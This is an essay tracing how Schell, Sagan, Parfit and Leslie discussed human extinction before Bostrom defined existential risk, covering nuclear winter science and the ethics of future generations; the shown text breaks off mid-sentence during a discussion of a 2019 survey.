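# Human extinction in Schell, Sagan, Parfit and Leslie, before Nick Bostrom's "existential risk"

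## What Bostrom defined in 2002, and whom he cited

An existential risk is a threat to the whole future of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), which he drafted in 2001. The definition covers any risk whose bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its ...". Human extinction, the death of the entire species, is the obvious case of the first outcome. In the second, which one can call curtailment, people or their successors live on but permanently lose most of what they could have become.

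Four writers had already argued about human extinction in the twenty years before Bostrom defined existential risk. Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, published *The Fate of the Earth* in 1982. The astronomer Carl Sagan began warning in 1983 of nuclear winter, the cold and dark that smoke from burning cities might cause. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, discussed extinction near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and the philosopher John Leslie devoted a book to it, *The End of the World*, in 1996. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan puts Schell, Parfit, Leslie and Bostrom on a single timeline in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), but publication dates establish only who came first. The best evidence of what Bostrom took from whom is his own notes and references, which show a less continuous line of influence.

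### From stolen cars to the end of humanity

Bostrom arrives at his definition by sorting risks by scope (how many people a risk threatens) and intensity (how badly it would affect each of them). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, which makes six categories.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Your car is stolen | A fatal car crash |
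| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

"Terminal" covers more than death. Bostrom's personal examples also include severe permanent brain injury and a lifetime in prison, because someone in that position can no longer live anything like the life they hoped for. Curtailment is therefore integral to the definition, as the equivalent of a life sentence for a whole species. "Global" covers humankind's successors as well as humankind, which is why the definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life rather than "humans". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) explains that if our descendants changed so much that biologists would no longer class them as *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a catastrophe and might be a very good thing.

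An existential risk must be both global and terminal. Genocide is terminal for a people, but the rest of humanity survives it. A conventional world war or a decade of Nazi-style world rule would be global, but humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom calls such risks "endurable", adding that this does not mean acceptable. He even excludes a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which might be terminal for the cities it hit without permanently thwarting humanity's potential.

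People learned to manage earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents by suffering them, recovering and doing better the next time, but nobody can learn that way from a disaster that allows no second try. Bostrom also thinks that, apart from rare asteroid or comet impacts, there was probably no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

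He then divides existential disasters into four classes, with names that play on T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending in a whimper. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of beings with bodies and minds greatly enhanced by technology. For instance, civilization might collapse and then lack the easily extracted coal and oil it needs to rebuild. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives, but only as a narrow and poor version of what was possible, perhaps under a world government with bad values and permanent power. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization develops, then slowly and irrevocably loses nearly everything worth having.

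Only bangs are sudden extinctions. Crunches and shrieks leave somebody alive, and a whimper may end in extinction, but slowly. Bostrom classes conquest by aliens as a whimper because he imagines it happening to a civilization spread so widely through space that destroying it would take a very long time. He judges crunches much less probable than bangs, but he thinks shrieks are likely enough to take seriously.

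Because of the word "posthumanity", Bostrom's scheme would count it as a crunch if people lived contentedly for a million years but never enhanced themselves. He accepts this implication, writing that a failure to develop technological civilization would itself be an existential disaster. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace this side of the paper to transhumanism, the view that humanity should use technology to get beyond its biological limits, and to a form of utilitarianism in which the goal is as much well-being in the universe as possible. Someone who holds neither view has every reason to fear a bang, and would probably fear an irreversible collapse too, but might not consider some of the other scenarios disasters.

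Bostrom raises a related difficulty. If part of what makes a posthuman future desirable is that the people alive today get to see it, then a perfectly smooth transition eighty years from now would count as an existential disaster, because almost all of them would be dead. He calls this a profound problem about value and declines to settle it.

### What "risk" means, and how much of it there is

Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some of the scientists involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because he defines probability subjectively, as the best estimate possible with the knowledge available at the time. By this definition, something is risky if nobody can yet rule out the harm, even if the harm later proves impossible. Bostrom later gave the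 example of an empty cave, which is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether there is a hungry lion inside.

This makes it easy for something to qualify as an existential risk. Bostrom counts nuclear war as one simply because we cannot be sure it wouldn't exterminate humankind. We can be sure of almost nothing, so almost anything would qualify. But a risk can qualify and still be tiny, so the important question is how large it is.

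Here the 2013 paper adds a useful warning about reassuring calculations. If an analysis finds a catastrophe extremely improbable, the chance that the analysis is wrong may be much larger than the chance it reports. The overall probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | analysis sound) × P(analysis sound) + P(catastrophe | analysis flawed) × P(analysis flawed)

In an invented example, the estimated probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis behind this estimate contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the probability of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of error then contributes one in a million, which is nearly all of the risk and makes the total about a thousand times the original estimate.

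In Bostrom's subjective opinion, it "would be misguided" to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, and the best estimate may be considerably higher. This often-quoted figure covers all four of his classes, so it is not a probability of extinction, and he attaches no date to it. He also doesn't derive it, saying only that the balance of evidence supports a substantial probability and that he lacks the room to go into details. He adds that even a probability of about 1% would deserve very serious attention given the stakes. By 2013 he was reporting estimates of 10–20% for the current century as fairly typical among people who had studied the matter, with the caution that they rest heavily on subjective judgment.

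Bostrom bases a rule of thumb called maxipok on the size of the stakes. The rule is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster.

### The citation record

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* has 104 references and cites Leslie's *The End of the World* in six places. Bostrom calls it an "excellent book" and recommends its first two chapters for a fuller discussion of some of the threats on his list. He takes from it a figure for the world's plutonium and some of his material on past mass extinctions, and he cites it in a note on how likely nuclear war seemed during the Cold War. He refers readers to its fourth chapter for the ethics of extinction. He also cites the book, along with Leslie's 1989 article "Risking the World's End" from the bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society, for the doomsday argument. This is the argument that, given our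 place in the sequence of human births, early extinction is more probable than we would otherwise think. Bostrom thinks it does not apply to our actual case. He also thanks Leslie for comments.

Bostrom's 2002 paper doesn't mention Parfit, Schell or Sagan in its text, notes or references. (The Schelling who appears there is the economist Thomas Schelling.) It mentions nuclear winter once, in a parenthesis, without a source. Bostrom uses Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* to show that fiction can help people imagine the end of humanity. Part of the reason for these omissions may be that he thought nuclear war was already well covered. He mentions a vast literature on its strategy and politics and says he has nothing to add to it.

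Parfit's absence is the more surprising, because Bostrom does raise the loss of future generations, meaning everyone who would have lived had humanity survived. It is the last of his four points about what makes existential risks special. We can't learn from them by trial and error. The institutions and attitudes we built for other dangers may not work for these. Protection against them benefits everyone, so markets will tend to supply too little of it. And if we count the welfare of future generations, the harm is multiplied by a further factor, whose size depends on whether and how much we discount future benefits.

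To discount a benefit is to give it less weight the later it comes. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for roughly one twenty-thousandth of a life today. With no discounting it counts in full, and the extra factor could be enormous. Bostrom cites two economics papers on discounting here, both from 2000, one by Andrew Caplin and John Leahy and the other by Schelling. He says little else about future generations in 2002, apart from a later phrase about them as stakeholders.

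Eleven years later, Bostrom made the loss of the future central to his argument that existential catastrophes are especially bad. He quoted at length Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Using Parfit's assumption that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and supposing a sustainable population of at least a billion, he calculated 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length. He also extended his grid's scale of scope beyond "global" to risks that affect many generations, and then to those that affect all or almost all of them. He thanked Parfit for comments and discussion. He still cited Leslie, both for one of the few scholarly treatments of human extinction and for the doomsday argument.

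Bostrom still cites neither Schell nor Sagan. The closest he comes is a note on Cold War peace activists who feared that a nuclear war could end all human life. He wonders whether extinction was really what moved them, and suggests they might have been just as worried if some people were guaranteed to survive.

Leslie's influence on the 2002 paper is documented, as is Parfit's on the 2013 paper. But in 2013 Bostrom introduces the comparison by saying that Parfit "made a similar point", which is not how writers usually acknowledge the source of an idea. As a philosopher writing about extinction in 2001, Bostrom had probably come across *Reasons and Persons*, but that is a guess, and he could have reached the same thought independently. From these two papers, we can establish only that Schell's and Sagan's ideas resemble Bostrom's.

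### Before 1982

The four earlier writers had predecessors. Moynihan argues that in ancient stories about the end of the world, something of value always outlasts the disaster, whether a god, an afterlife or a world reborn. The idea that humans might die out while the universe carried on without them is a few centuries old. He finds the first naturalistic speculation about it in the 1750s, when many still assumed that humans would evolve again. By 1800 the French zoologist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct prehistoric species, and Darwin later helped to place humans in the same natural order as the animals that had vanished. But Beard and Torres point out that scientists agreed on hardly any mechanism that could kill everyone until the second half of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons changed that, and some of the people who had built them were among the first to raise the alarm.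 Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, describe how scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later its cover carried the Doomsday Clock, set at seven minutes to midnight. The editor moved it to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet test, and it stood at two in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both exploded thermonuclear bombs. In 1955, 27 years before Schell published his book, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with such bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", most of it slowly, through disease.

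"Might possibly" leaves three questions open. Could a nuclear war kill everyone, or would some people survive and start again? Why would killing everyone be so much worse than killing almost everyone? How likely is extinction, from nuclear war or anything else? Bostrom's definition involves all three questions, while Schell, Sagan, Parfit and Leslie mostly addressed them separately. The factual question of whether humanity can be destroyed has to come first, because the other two matter much less if it cannot.

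## Could a nuclear war kill everyone? Schell's and Sagan's evidence

During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders warned that nuclear war would end nations, civilization or the human race, often without distinguishing between them. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) objected that these outcomes differ enormously and need separate evidence. His first chapter starts with single cities, Hiroshima and then New York, before moving to a whole country and finally the species. He wrote it before the research on nuclear winter, so it shows how strong the case for extinction was without that research.

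### A republic of insects and grass

Schell imagines a Soviet attack on the United States with 10,000 megatons of explosive power, equal to about 800,000 Hiroshima bombs. (A megaton equals a million tons of TNT.) He calls this an assumption and not a prediction, because nobody knows what leaders would do once a war had begun. At the time, 60% of Americans lived on 18,000 square miles of land, and 300 one-megaton bombs, or 3% of the attack, could cover all of it with lethal heat and blast. Henry Kendall, a physicist at MIT, told Schell that the Soviets could aim two bombs at each missile silo and still have enough left to hit every town of 1,500 people.

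Fallout would kill most of the others. A bomb that explodes at ground level sucks up earth and debris, which come back down as radioactive ash. Schell calculates that if all the bombs exploded this way, the average dose across the country in the first week would exceed 10,000 rems. About 500 rems would kill half of all healthy young adults. Cattle, birds and pine trees die at roughly the same doses as people. Most crops die below 5,000 rems, but many insects and grasses can survive far more, so the country would become what Schell calls "a republic of insects and grass".

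Schell also considers a smaller attack, with a few hundred megatons on cities, which tens of millions of Americans might survive. They would have almost no economy left. Modern farms need fertilizer, fuel, machinery, pesticides and trucks, and all of these would disappear at once. The survivors could not go back to medieval farming either, because it took a great deal of knowledge that hardly anyone still has. His example is a city bus driver, used to shopping at a supermarket, who has to work out how to grow his own food.

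But all this happens in the countries under attack, so a farmer in the Southern Hemisphere would still be alive. Schell suggests that the superpowers, as they were being destroyed, might also bomb countries such as Mexico, Nigeria or Australia to stop them from dominating what was left of the world. That is possible, but it is a guess about what a few leaders would be thinking, and he admits that nobody can know this. To show that a nuclear war could kill everyone, he needs effects that reach the whole world.

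Schell finds three such effects. The first is worldwide fallout, fine particles that rise so high that they lose most of their radioactivity in the months or years before they come down. Schell relies on a 1975 report by the National Academy of Sciences, which estimated a dose of about four rems per person in the Northern Hemisphere, spread over decades, and a third of that in the Southern. Cancer deaths would rise by about 2%. These figures don't support the plot of *On the Beach*, in which drifting fallout kills the last people in Australia. The second effect is cooling, which scientists at the time estimated at around two degrees Fahrenheit in total. That might end wheat farming in Canada, but it would not cause human extinction.

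Schell's best candidate is the third effect, the loss of ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. A nuclear fireball burns nitrogen in the air, and the resulting oxides rise into the layer and destroy ozone. The 1975 report estimated a loss of 30–70% in the Northern Hemisphere and 20–40% in the Southern, with recovery taking perhaps thirty years. After a 70% loss, ten minutes outdoors would cause an incapacitating sunburn, which would make it hard to grow food. People could protect their eyes with goggles, but Frederick Urbach, an expert on ultraviolet light, told Schell that a loss much above 50% would eventually blind mammals, birds and insects. Many plants depend on those insects for pollination. Ocean life might suffer too. Researchers found that a single-celled alga that dives for safety when the sun comes out would die on the way down if there were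 16% less ozone.

### The argument from ignorance

Schell doesn't claim that these effects would together cause extinction. His main point is that scientists noticed them late. In 1954 fallout from a test at Bikini Atoll came down on islanders and American servicemen whom the test's designers had thought safe. It took scientists until around 1960, after more than a decade of testing, to recognize the importance of the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, which can knock out electrical equipment across a continent. They recognized the danger to ozone only in the 1970s, after they had begun to worry about supersonic aircraft. If possibly the gravest global effect of nuclear war had escaped notice for a quarter of a century, there might well be others. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment, since we have only one Earth.

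Schell concludes that a full-scale nuclear war "could lead to the extinction of mankind". For that to happen, he says, a war would have to occur, the two sides would have to use all their weapons, the global effects would have to be severe, and the living world would have to collapse under them. He grants that these conditions give good reason to think extinction unlikely, even if there is a war.

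This is a convincing case against ruling out extinction, and it resembles Bostrom's reason for counting the first atomic test as a risk. But it doesn't show how probable extinction is. Unknown effects might reduce the damage as well as increase it, and a list of harmful surprises leaves out the fears that proved unfounded, such as the fear that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

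In 1982, the year Schell's book was published, Paul Crutzen and John Birks put forward the idea behind nuclear winter in the journal *Ambio*, according to Resources' *thoughts on nuclear winter*. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then calculated the effects in a study known by their initials, TTAPS. Sagan explained the results to readers of *Foreign Affairs* in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*.

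Sagan and his colleagues came to the subject from research on the atmosphere of Mars, not from reading Schell. But Sagan knew *The Fate of the Earth* and defends it by name, though this doesn't show that he took any of his science from it. He complains that critics have called it and *On the Beach* disreputable, when respected scientists of very different politics had issued equally dire warnings. One of those he quotes is the physicist Edward Teller, later a leading critic of nuclear winter, who wrote in 1947 that one could imagine an atomic war endangering "the survival of man".

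Burning cities give off enormous amounts of black, oily smoke, which rises into the upper troposphere, the top of the layer where weather happens. Firestorms may carry some of it into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The soot absorbs sunlight, warming the air around it while the ground below cools. Brian Martin adds in *Nuclear winter* that soot still lets infrared heat from the ground escape to space. The ground therefore keeps losing heat but gets much less of it from the sun.

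In the baseline case of TTAPS, the two sides set off 10,400 explosions with a total yield of 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it on cities and industry. Average daylight in the Northern Hemisphere falls to a few percent of normal, a level at which many plants can barely make as much food as they use. Sagan gives a temperature drop of 40°C as an example of the model's predictions. The drop in a typical ice age is about 10°C. After the Tambora volcano erupted in 1815, a global cooling of only 1°C caused a "year without a summer" in Europe and America. Unlike an ice age, a nuclear winter would end within months or a few years.

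That is long enough for people to starve. A fall of 12–15°C would by itself destroy American wheat and corn crops. Stored grain might feed the population for more than a year, but American cities held only about a week's food, and little of the grain would reach them without transport and civil order. Japan imported three-quarters of its food, and many poorer countries also depended on imports, so large numbers of people would starve even where neither the bombs nor the cold had reached.

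The cold might reach the Southern Hemisphere too. Sagan argues that the heated soot would change the circulation of the atmosphere and cross the equator within weeks. Schell's argument lacked this step, a severe effect on the climate that could spread to countries with no part in the war. But Sagan expects less cold and darkness in the Southern Hemisphere, and allows that Argentina, Australia and South Africa might keep their farms going at first.

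Perhaps the most striking result is for a much smaller war, in which a thousand warheads set fire to the centers of 100 cities. Their total yield is 100 megatons, less than 1% of the world's strategic arsenals, but the temperature still falls for a time by about as much as in an ice age. This result depends partly on TTAPS's more pessimistic assumption that 3.3% of the burned material goes up as smoke, compared with 1.1% for city centers in the baseline case.

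Sagan infers a threshold beyond which the climate effects rapidly become severe. He calls it very rough and gives two versions. The first is a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 large ones at ground level on targets such as missile silos. The second is somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads.

The TTAPS model was also very simple. It had only one dimension, so soot could move up and down but not sideways. Sagan's preliminary estimate was that air circulation would reduce the cooling by some 30%, for example from 40°C to 30°C. He left this correction out of his discussion to give "a small margin of safety". He also left out an effect that would make things worse. Warm, sooty air above cold ground hardly mixes, so the soot might stay up longer than in the model, and the worst of the cold and dark might last more than a year.

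### What the biologists claimed

Forty biologists met in April 1983 to consider what the TTAPS results would mean for living things. They thought there might eventually be no human survivors in the Northern Hemisphere, but they were more cautious about the species as a whole. In the published paper, *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war*, Ehrlich and colleagues (1983) wrote that the human population "conceivably could be reduced to prehistoric levels or below" and that extinction "cannot be excluded".

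The biologists say that extinction is possible, but they don't say that it is likely or estimate its probability. They worry that survivors would face cold, darkness, radiation, hunger and social collapse all at once. Sagan adds that these stresses might do far more harm together than separately, and that nobody had tested the combination of cold, dark, radiation and toxic smoke even in an aquarium. This is Schell's argument from ignorance again, but with a much more powerful mechanism to support it. Sagan also makes Schell's point about surprises, saying that the effects earlier studies overlooked had almost always made things worse. But he accepts that we can't know that the worst would happen.

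### Where the science stands now

Teller drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Teller did not directly deny that the climate might cool, but argued that too much was unknown to say how a war would change it. One contributor to a Cold War volume from the National Academies found this kind of reasoning inconsistent, because military planners always prepared for the worst the Soviet Union could do, but some people wanted them to assume the best about nuclear winter until somebody proved otherwise.

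The original temperature estimates did not last long. Thompson and Schneider (1986) reexamined the question in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, and American and international agencies funded several large studies. According to Ross, this work moderated the most extreme predictions of freezing but confirmed that a war between the superpowers would be catastrophic for the climate. Interest faded with the end of the Cold War but revived in the 2000s, when, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024), researchers began to worry about the growing arsenals of India and Pakistan.

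The newer models gave alarming results even for smaller arsenals. Ross cites a finding that a war between the United States and Russia could still cool the planet at least as much as the coldest part of the last ice age, and another that a war between India and Pakistan could cut China's rice crop for a decade. Scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons dispute that the cooling would be so severe. Both sides largely agree that the whole world would cool substantially if a lot of soot rose high enough, but they disagree about whether it would. Ross thinks the weapons laboratories' interests help to explain the disagreement, which may be true, but those interests aren't evidence of how high the soot would rise.

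The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by Congress. The committee did no modeling of its own, and its remit excluded fallout. It found uncertainty at every step, from how much fuel a modern city contains to how well rain would clear the smoke, and these uncertainties accumulate. It also noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than exist today. The largest war in its own scenarios involves 2,000 warheads, which is much smaller than the TTAPS baseline but at the top of Sagan's rough range for the threshold.

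The committee expects cooling and changes in rainfall to reduce harvests and livestock, but says there are major gaps in what we know about how much. The case for a worldwide famine after a large war is serious, but it depends on the soot reaching the upper atmosphere. According to an opinion article on Common Dreams, recent research suggests hundreds of millions or billions of deaths. This is a second-hand figure from a campaigning piece, so it indicates only the scale people have in mind.

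The evidence for extinction is much weaker. The summary of the 2025 review discusses local extinctions of other species, but not human extinction. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the review's launch, the National Academies urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases. That advice is sensible for most purposes, but human extinction, if possible at all, is an extreme case. In a world of more than eight billion people, a war that killed billions could still leave billions alive. Neither Schell nor the biologists of 1983 showed what would kill the last survivors.

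## Why extinction would be worse than mass death: Schell, Sagan and Parfit

Schell, Sagan and Parfit all thought a nuclear war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that left a few million survivors. The death tolls would be nearly the same, but the survivors could have descendants. The three published this idea between 1982 and 1984, though they measured the loss in different ways.

### The second death

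In the Bible, God makes Adam and Eve mortal for eating from the tree of knowledge. Schell writes in his second chapter that our species has now eaten more of the fruit and faces a "second death", the death of mankind. To distinguish this from the deaths of individuals, he imagines two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions, but a few million people survive on a habitable Earth and may one day repopulate it. In the other, a substance in the environment sterilizes everyone but does no other harm. "Not one life would have been shortened by a single day", Schell writes, but the species would die.

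Schell's example of a sterilizing substance involves only the loss of future generations, which he calls "in a sense even huger" than the untimely death of everyone alive. A war that caused extinction would bring both losses, and he worries that people would be too stunned by the billions of deaths to notice the loss of future generations.

Schell sees that if preventing people from ever existing is a crime, it is hard to say who the victim is, since the unborn aren't waiting somewhere to be let into life. He looks for an answer among the living. He takes from the political thinker Hannah Arendt the idea of a "common world", meaning the cities, institutions, art and science that we enter at birth and leave behind at death. We share it with people who lived before us and people who will come after us, and extinction would end it. Schell even grants that human extinction might be an evolutionary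 setback no greater than the loss of the dinosaurs when seen from outside, and that it looks immense only from within human life.

These arguments don't depend on counting the unborn, but at the end of his first chapter Schell also makes a mathematical one. The risk of extinction may be small, he says, but the stake is infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concludes that, morally, we should treat the possibility that a nuclear war would end our species as if it were a certainty.

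People usually weigh a risk by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. If the size is infinite, the expected loss is infinite for every probability above zero, so a 50% risk of extinction is no worse than a risk of one in a billion. This makes it impossible to decide which risk to deal with first, and it undermines Schell's case for disarmament. He argues that nobody can unlearn the physics behind nuclear weapons, so humanity will always be able to destroy itself. He imagines a clock that shows how much time people can be sure they have left. Taking the warheads off their missiles would move the hands back, and destroying them would move the hands back further, but no generation could put the clock away. The risk therefore never reaches zero, and if the stake is infinite, the expected loss after total disarmament is the same as before.

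One could instead treat extinction as infinitely bad and choose whatever makes it least likely. This rule ranks risks and resembles Bostrom's maxipok, but taken strictly, it would mean sacrificing anything else for the tiniest reduction in the risk of extinction. Schell calls his infinity an analogy. He also argues that we have no right to gamble when losing would mean that nobody ever gets another chance, which is a better argument and doesn't depend on infinity.

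### Five hundred trillion people

Sagan was answering people who thought extinction would be only about ten times as bad as a war that killed several hundred million people, because it would kill about ten times as many. He objected that this counts only those who die in the war. He said that if he had to put extinction into numbers, he would include the people who would never be born.

He assumes that the population stays the same, that people live for about 100 years on average, and that humanity lasts ten million years, which he gives as typical for a successful species. He doesn't state the population, but his total implies five billion:

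(10,000,000 years ÷ 100 years per life) × 5 billion people = 500 trillion people

That is a million times the death toll of a war that kills 500 million, so Sagan concludes that the stakes of extinction are a million times greater.

With a finite total, probability matters again. A 10% risk of extinction means an expected loss of 50 trillion future people, and a 1% risk means five trillion, so reducing the risk from 10% to 1% is well worth doing. Sagan says that it is wise to contemplate the worst "especially when its probability is not extremely small". But his total is still large enough to outweigh nearly everything else. By his count, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 500 million people. Anyone who finds that absurd must either reject the count or deny that we should simply multiply it by the probability.

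The comparison depends less on the exact inputs than on whether future people count in full. Bostrom's 2013 figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives is twenty times Sagan's 500 trillion, because Bostrom assumed a future a hundred times as long and a fifth of the population. Sagan's assumptions imply 50 million births a year. If we discount future births at 1% a year, all 500 trillion people count for about as much as five billion people today. Extinction would then be about twenty times as bad as the war that kills 500 million, rather than a million times.

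Sagan also mentions measures of the loss that don't involve counting people, including science and culture, the long evolution of life on Earth, and the meaning of our ancestors' lives, since they helped build a future for their descendants. The last measure is unusual because it implies that extinction would take something from the dead as well as the unborn. He calls extinction "the undoing of the human enterprise", an idea close to Schell's common world.

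### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit raises the subject in the last two pages of the main text of *Reasons and Persons*. He asks the reader to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Everyone can agree that each outcome is worse than the one before, but Parfit asks which step is bigger. He expects most people to say the step from peace to the 99% war. He thinks the step from 99% to 100% is "very much greater".

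In a world of five billion people, the 99% war would kill 4.95 billion, and the 100% war would kill only another 50 million. Parfit cares so much about those 50 million because of the time that lies ahead. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If civilization lasted that long and we compared its whole history to a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

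Parfit says that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regard extinction as a vast reduction in that sum. Parfit cites the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought the destruction of mankind would be by far the greatest conceivable crime. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness. They care about the sciences, the arts and progress toward a just worldwide community, and would say that the highest achievements are still to come. Parfit's own example is ethics without religion, which hardly anyone had made their life's work before the twentieth century. He thinks many people have studied it systematically only since about 1960, so a great deal might be left to discover.

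Parfit needed the second group because he didn't trust the first group's theory, classical utilitarianism. It leads to what he calls the Repugnant Conclusion: however large and happy a population is, some much bigger population would be better, even if its members had lives barely worth living. He spent the last part of his book looking for a theory that would avoid this conclusion and solve several related problems. He called it Theory X and admitted that he hadn't found it. If people who disagree about what makes a future valuable can still agree about extinction, we can try to prevent extinction without waiting for Theory X. But the two groups don't include everyone, and Parfit doesn't ask here how someone who thinks we can't wrong people by failing to create them would respond.

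It is unclear whether Parfit took any of this from Schell. He knew of *The Fate of the Earth*, which is in his bibliography, but his index gives no other page for Schell. Their thought experiments also differ. Schell imagines extinction without the deaths, while Parfit compares catastrophes that kill nearly the same number of people but differ in whether anyone survives. Parfit's bibliography doesn't list Sagan.

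The philosopher Jefferson McMahan drew a political conclusion from the same concern in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, an essay that Parfit commented on and listed as forthcoming. McMahan compares nuclear war with Soviet domination and argues that the worse war is by comparison, the more risk of domination we should accept for a given reduction in the risk of war. His central assumption is that ensuring future generations exist is of the utmost moral importance. He concludes that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally than to continue its current policy of deterrence, though he allows that a much smaller arsenal might be better than either. His argument depends on comparing probabilities, so it could not work with Schell's infinite stake, since both policies leave some chance of extinction.

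### If the survivors never rebuild

Parfit doesn't spell it out, but his ranking depends on the survivors of the 99% war eventually recovering. Suppose instead that fifty million people survive and their descendants farm and raise children for a billion years, but never rebuild science, cities or anything like a world community.

For those who care about the arts and sciences, the 99% war has now destroyed almost everything that matters, and the deaths of the last 50 million would add comparatively little. Classical utilitarians would see more left to lose. If 50 million people were alive at any time and each lived for 100 years, there would be 500 trillion lives over the billion years, which happens to be Sagan's total. But a population of five billion would have produced a hundred times as many. Even if life in the ruins were as good as life in peacetime, the 99% war would have destroyed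 99% of the future's value, so both groups would now say that the step from peace to the 99% war was the bigger one.

In Bostrom's terms, this war is an existential disaster without extinction, a case of curtailment. Parfit's two reasons for fearing extinction apply equally to a permanent collapse, but his three outcomes don't include one.

### Worse for whom?

On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. Schell's sterilizing substance would be bad for the living. They couldn't have children, and the last of them would grow old with no younger people to help them. But it wouldn't be bad for the people who never came to exist, because there are no such people. If we count only the victims, Parfit's 100% war is worse than his 99% war only because it kills 50 million more people.

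Parfit argued against the person-affecting view using what he called the Non-Identity Problem. Suppose we use up the Earth's resources instead of conserving them. This changes how people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so that after a few centuries no one alive would have existed if we had conserved resources. Their lives are not as good as the lives of the people who would have existed instead, but they are still worth living. Our choice was therefore worse for none of them, so the person-affecting view implies that there was nothing wrong with it, which Parfit thought was obviously false.

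This is a serious problem for the person-affecting view, but it doesn't settle the question of extinction. In the resources case, there will be people whichever policy we choose, and one group will live better than the other, whereas with extinction there is no other group to compare. Someone could accept that any future people should have good lives, if there are going to be any, and still deny that there have to be any. To count extinction as a loss of future lives, we must also claim that it is good for more happy people to exist, or that we benefit people by bringing them into existence. Parfit thought the claim about benefit was defensible.

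In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of Parfit's book, Robert Adams (1989) finds that claim obviously correct but doesn't want to rest our duties to the future on it. He doubts that we can rank whole futures containing entirely different people as better or worse overall. He starts instead from a project that he thinks humanity already shares, which includes the search for knowledge, the hope of a more just society, particular cultural traditions with their accidental features, and people's interest in the lives of their children and grandchildren. He argues that we owe this project some loyalty, and that part of what matters about the future is its connection with the present and the past.

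Schell briefly imagines a gifted new animal that evolves after us and studies the traces of our self-destruction. If its science and art surpassed ours, people who value such achievements for their own sake would have much less to regret. For Adams, the human project would still have ended. Adams's account explains why extinction is worse than mass death without counting anyone who hasn't been born. But it doesn't show how much worse, so it is little help in deciding what we should give up to prevent extinction. He also leaves to other work the question of why caring about the project isn't optional.

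Philosophers still disagree about this. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or early death. Those who hold an "equivalence view", including Torres, think nothing else about extinction is bad. Those who hold a "further-loss view" think the absence of humanity is an additional loss, and Torres gives Parfit as the famous example. "Pro-extinctionists" think it would be better if we no longer existed, though most reject any violent means of bringing that about.

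This division suggests a cleaner test than Schell's sterilizing substance, which harms the living by taking away a choice. In this test, everyone freely decides not to have children. On an equivalence view, this need not involve anything bad. Sidgwick, however, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

### Asking the public

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the death toll of the smaller catastrophe from 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last then said which difference was bigger, the one between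 the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third.

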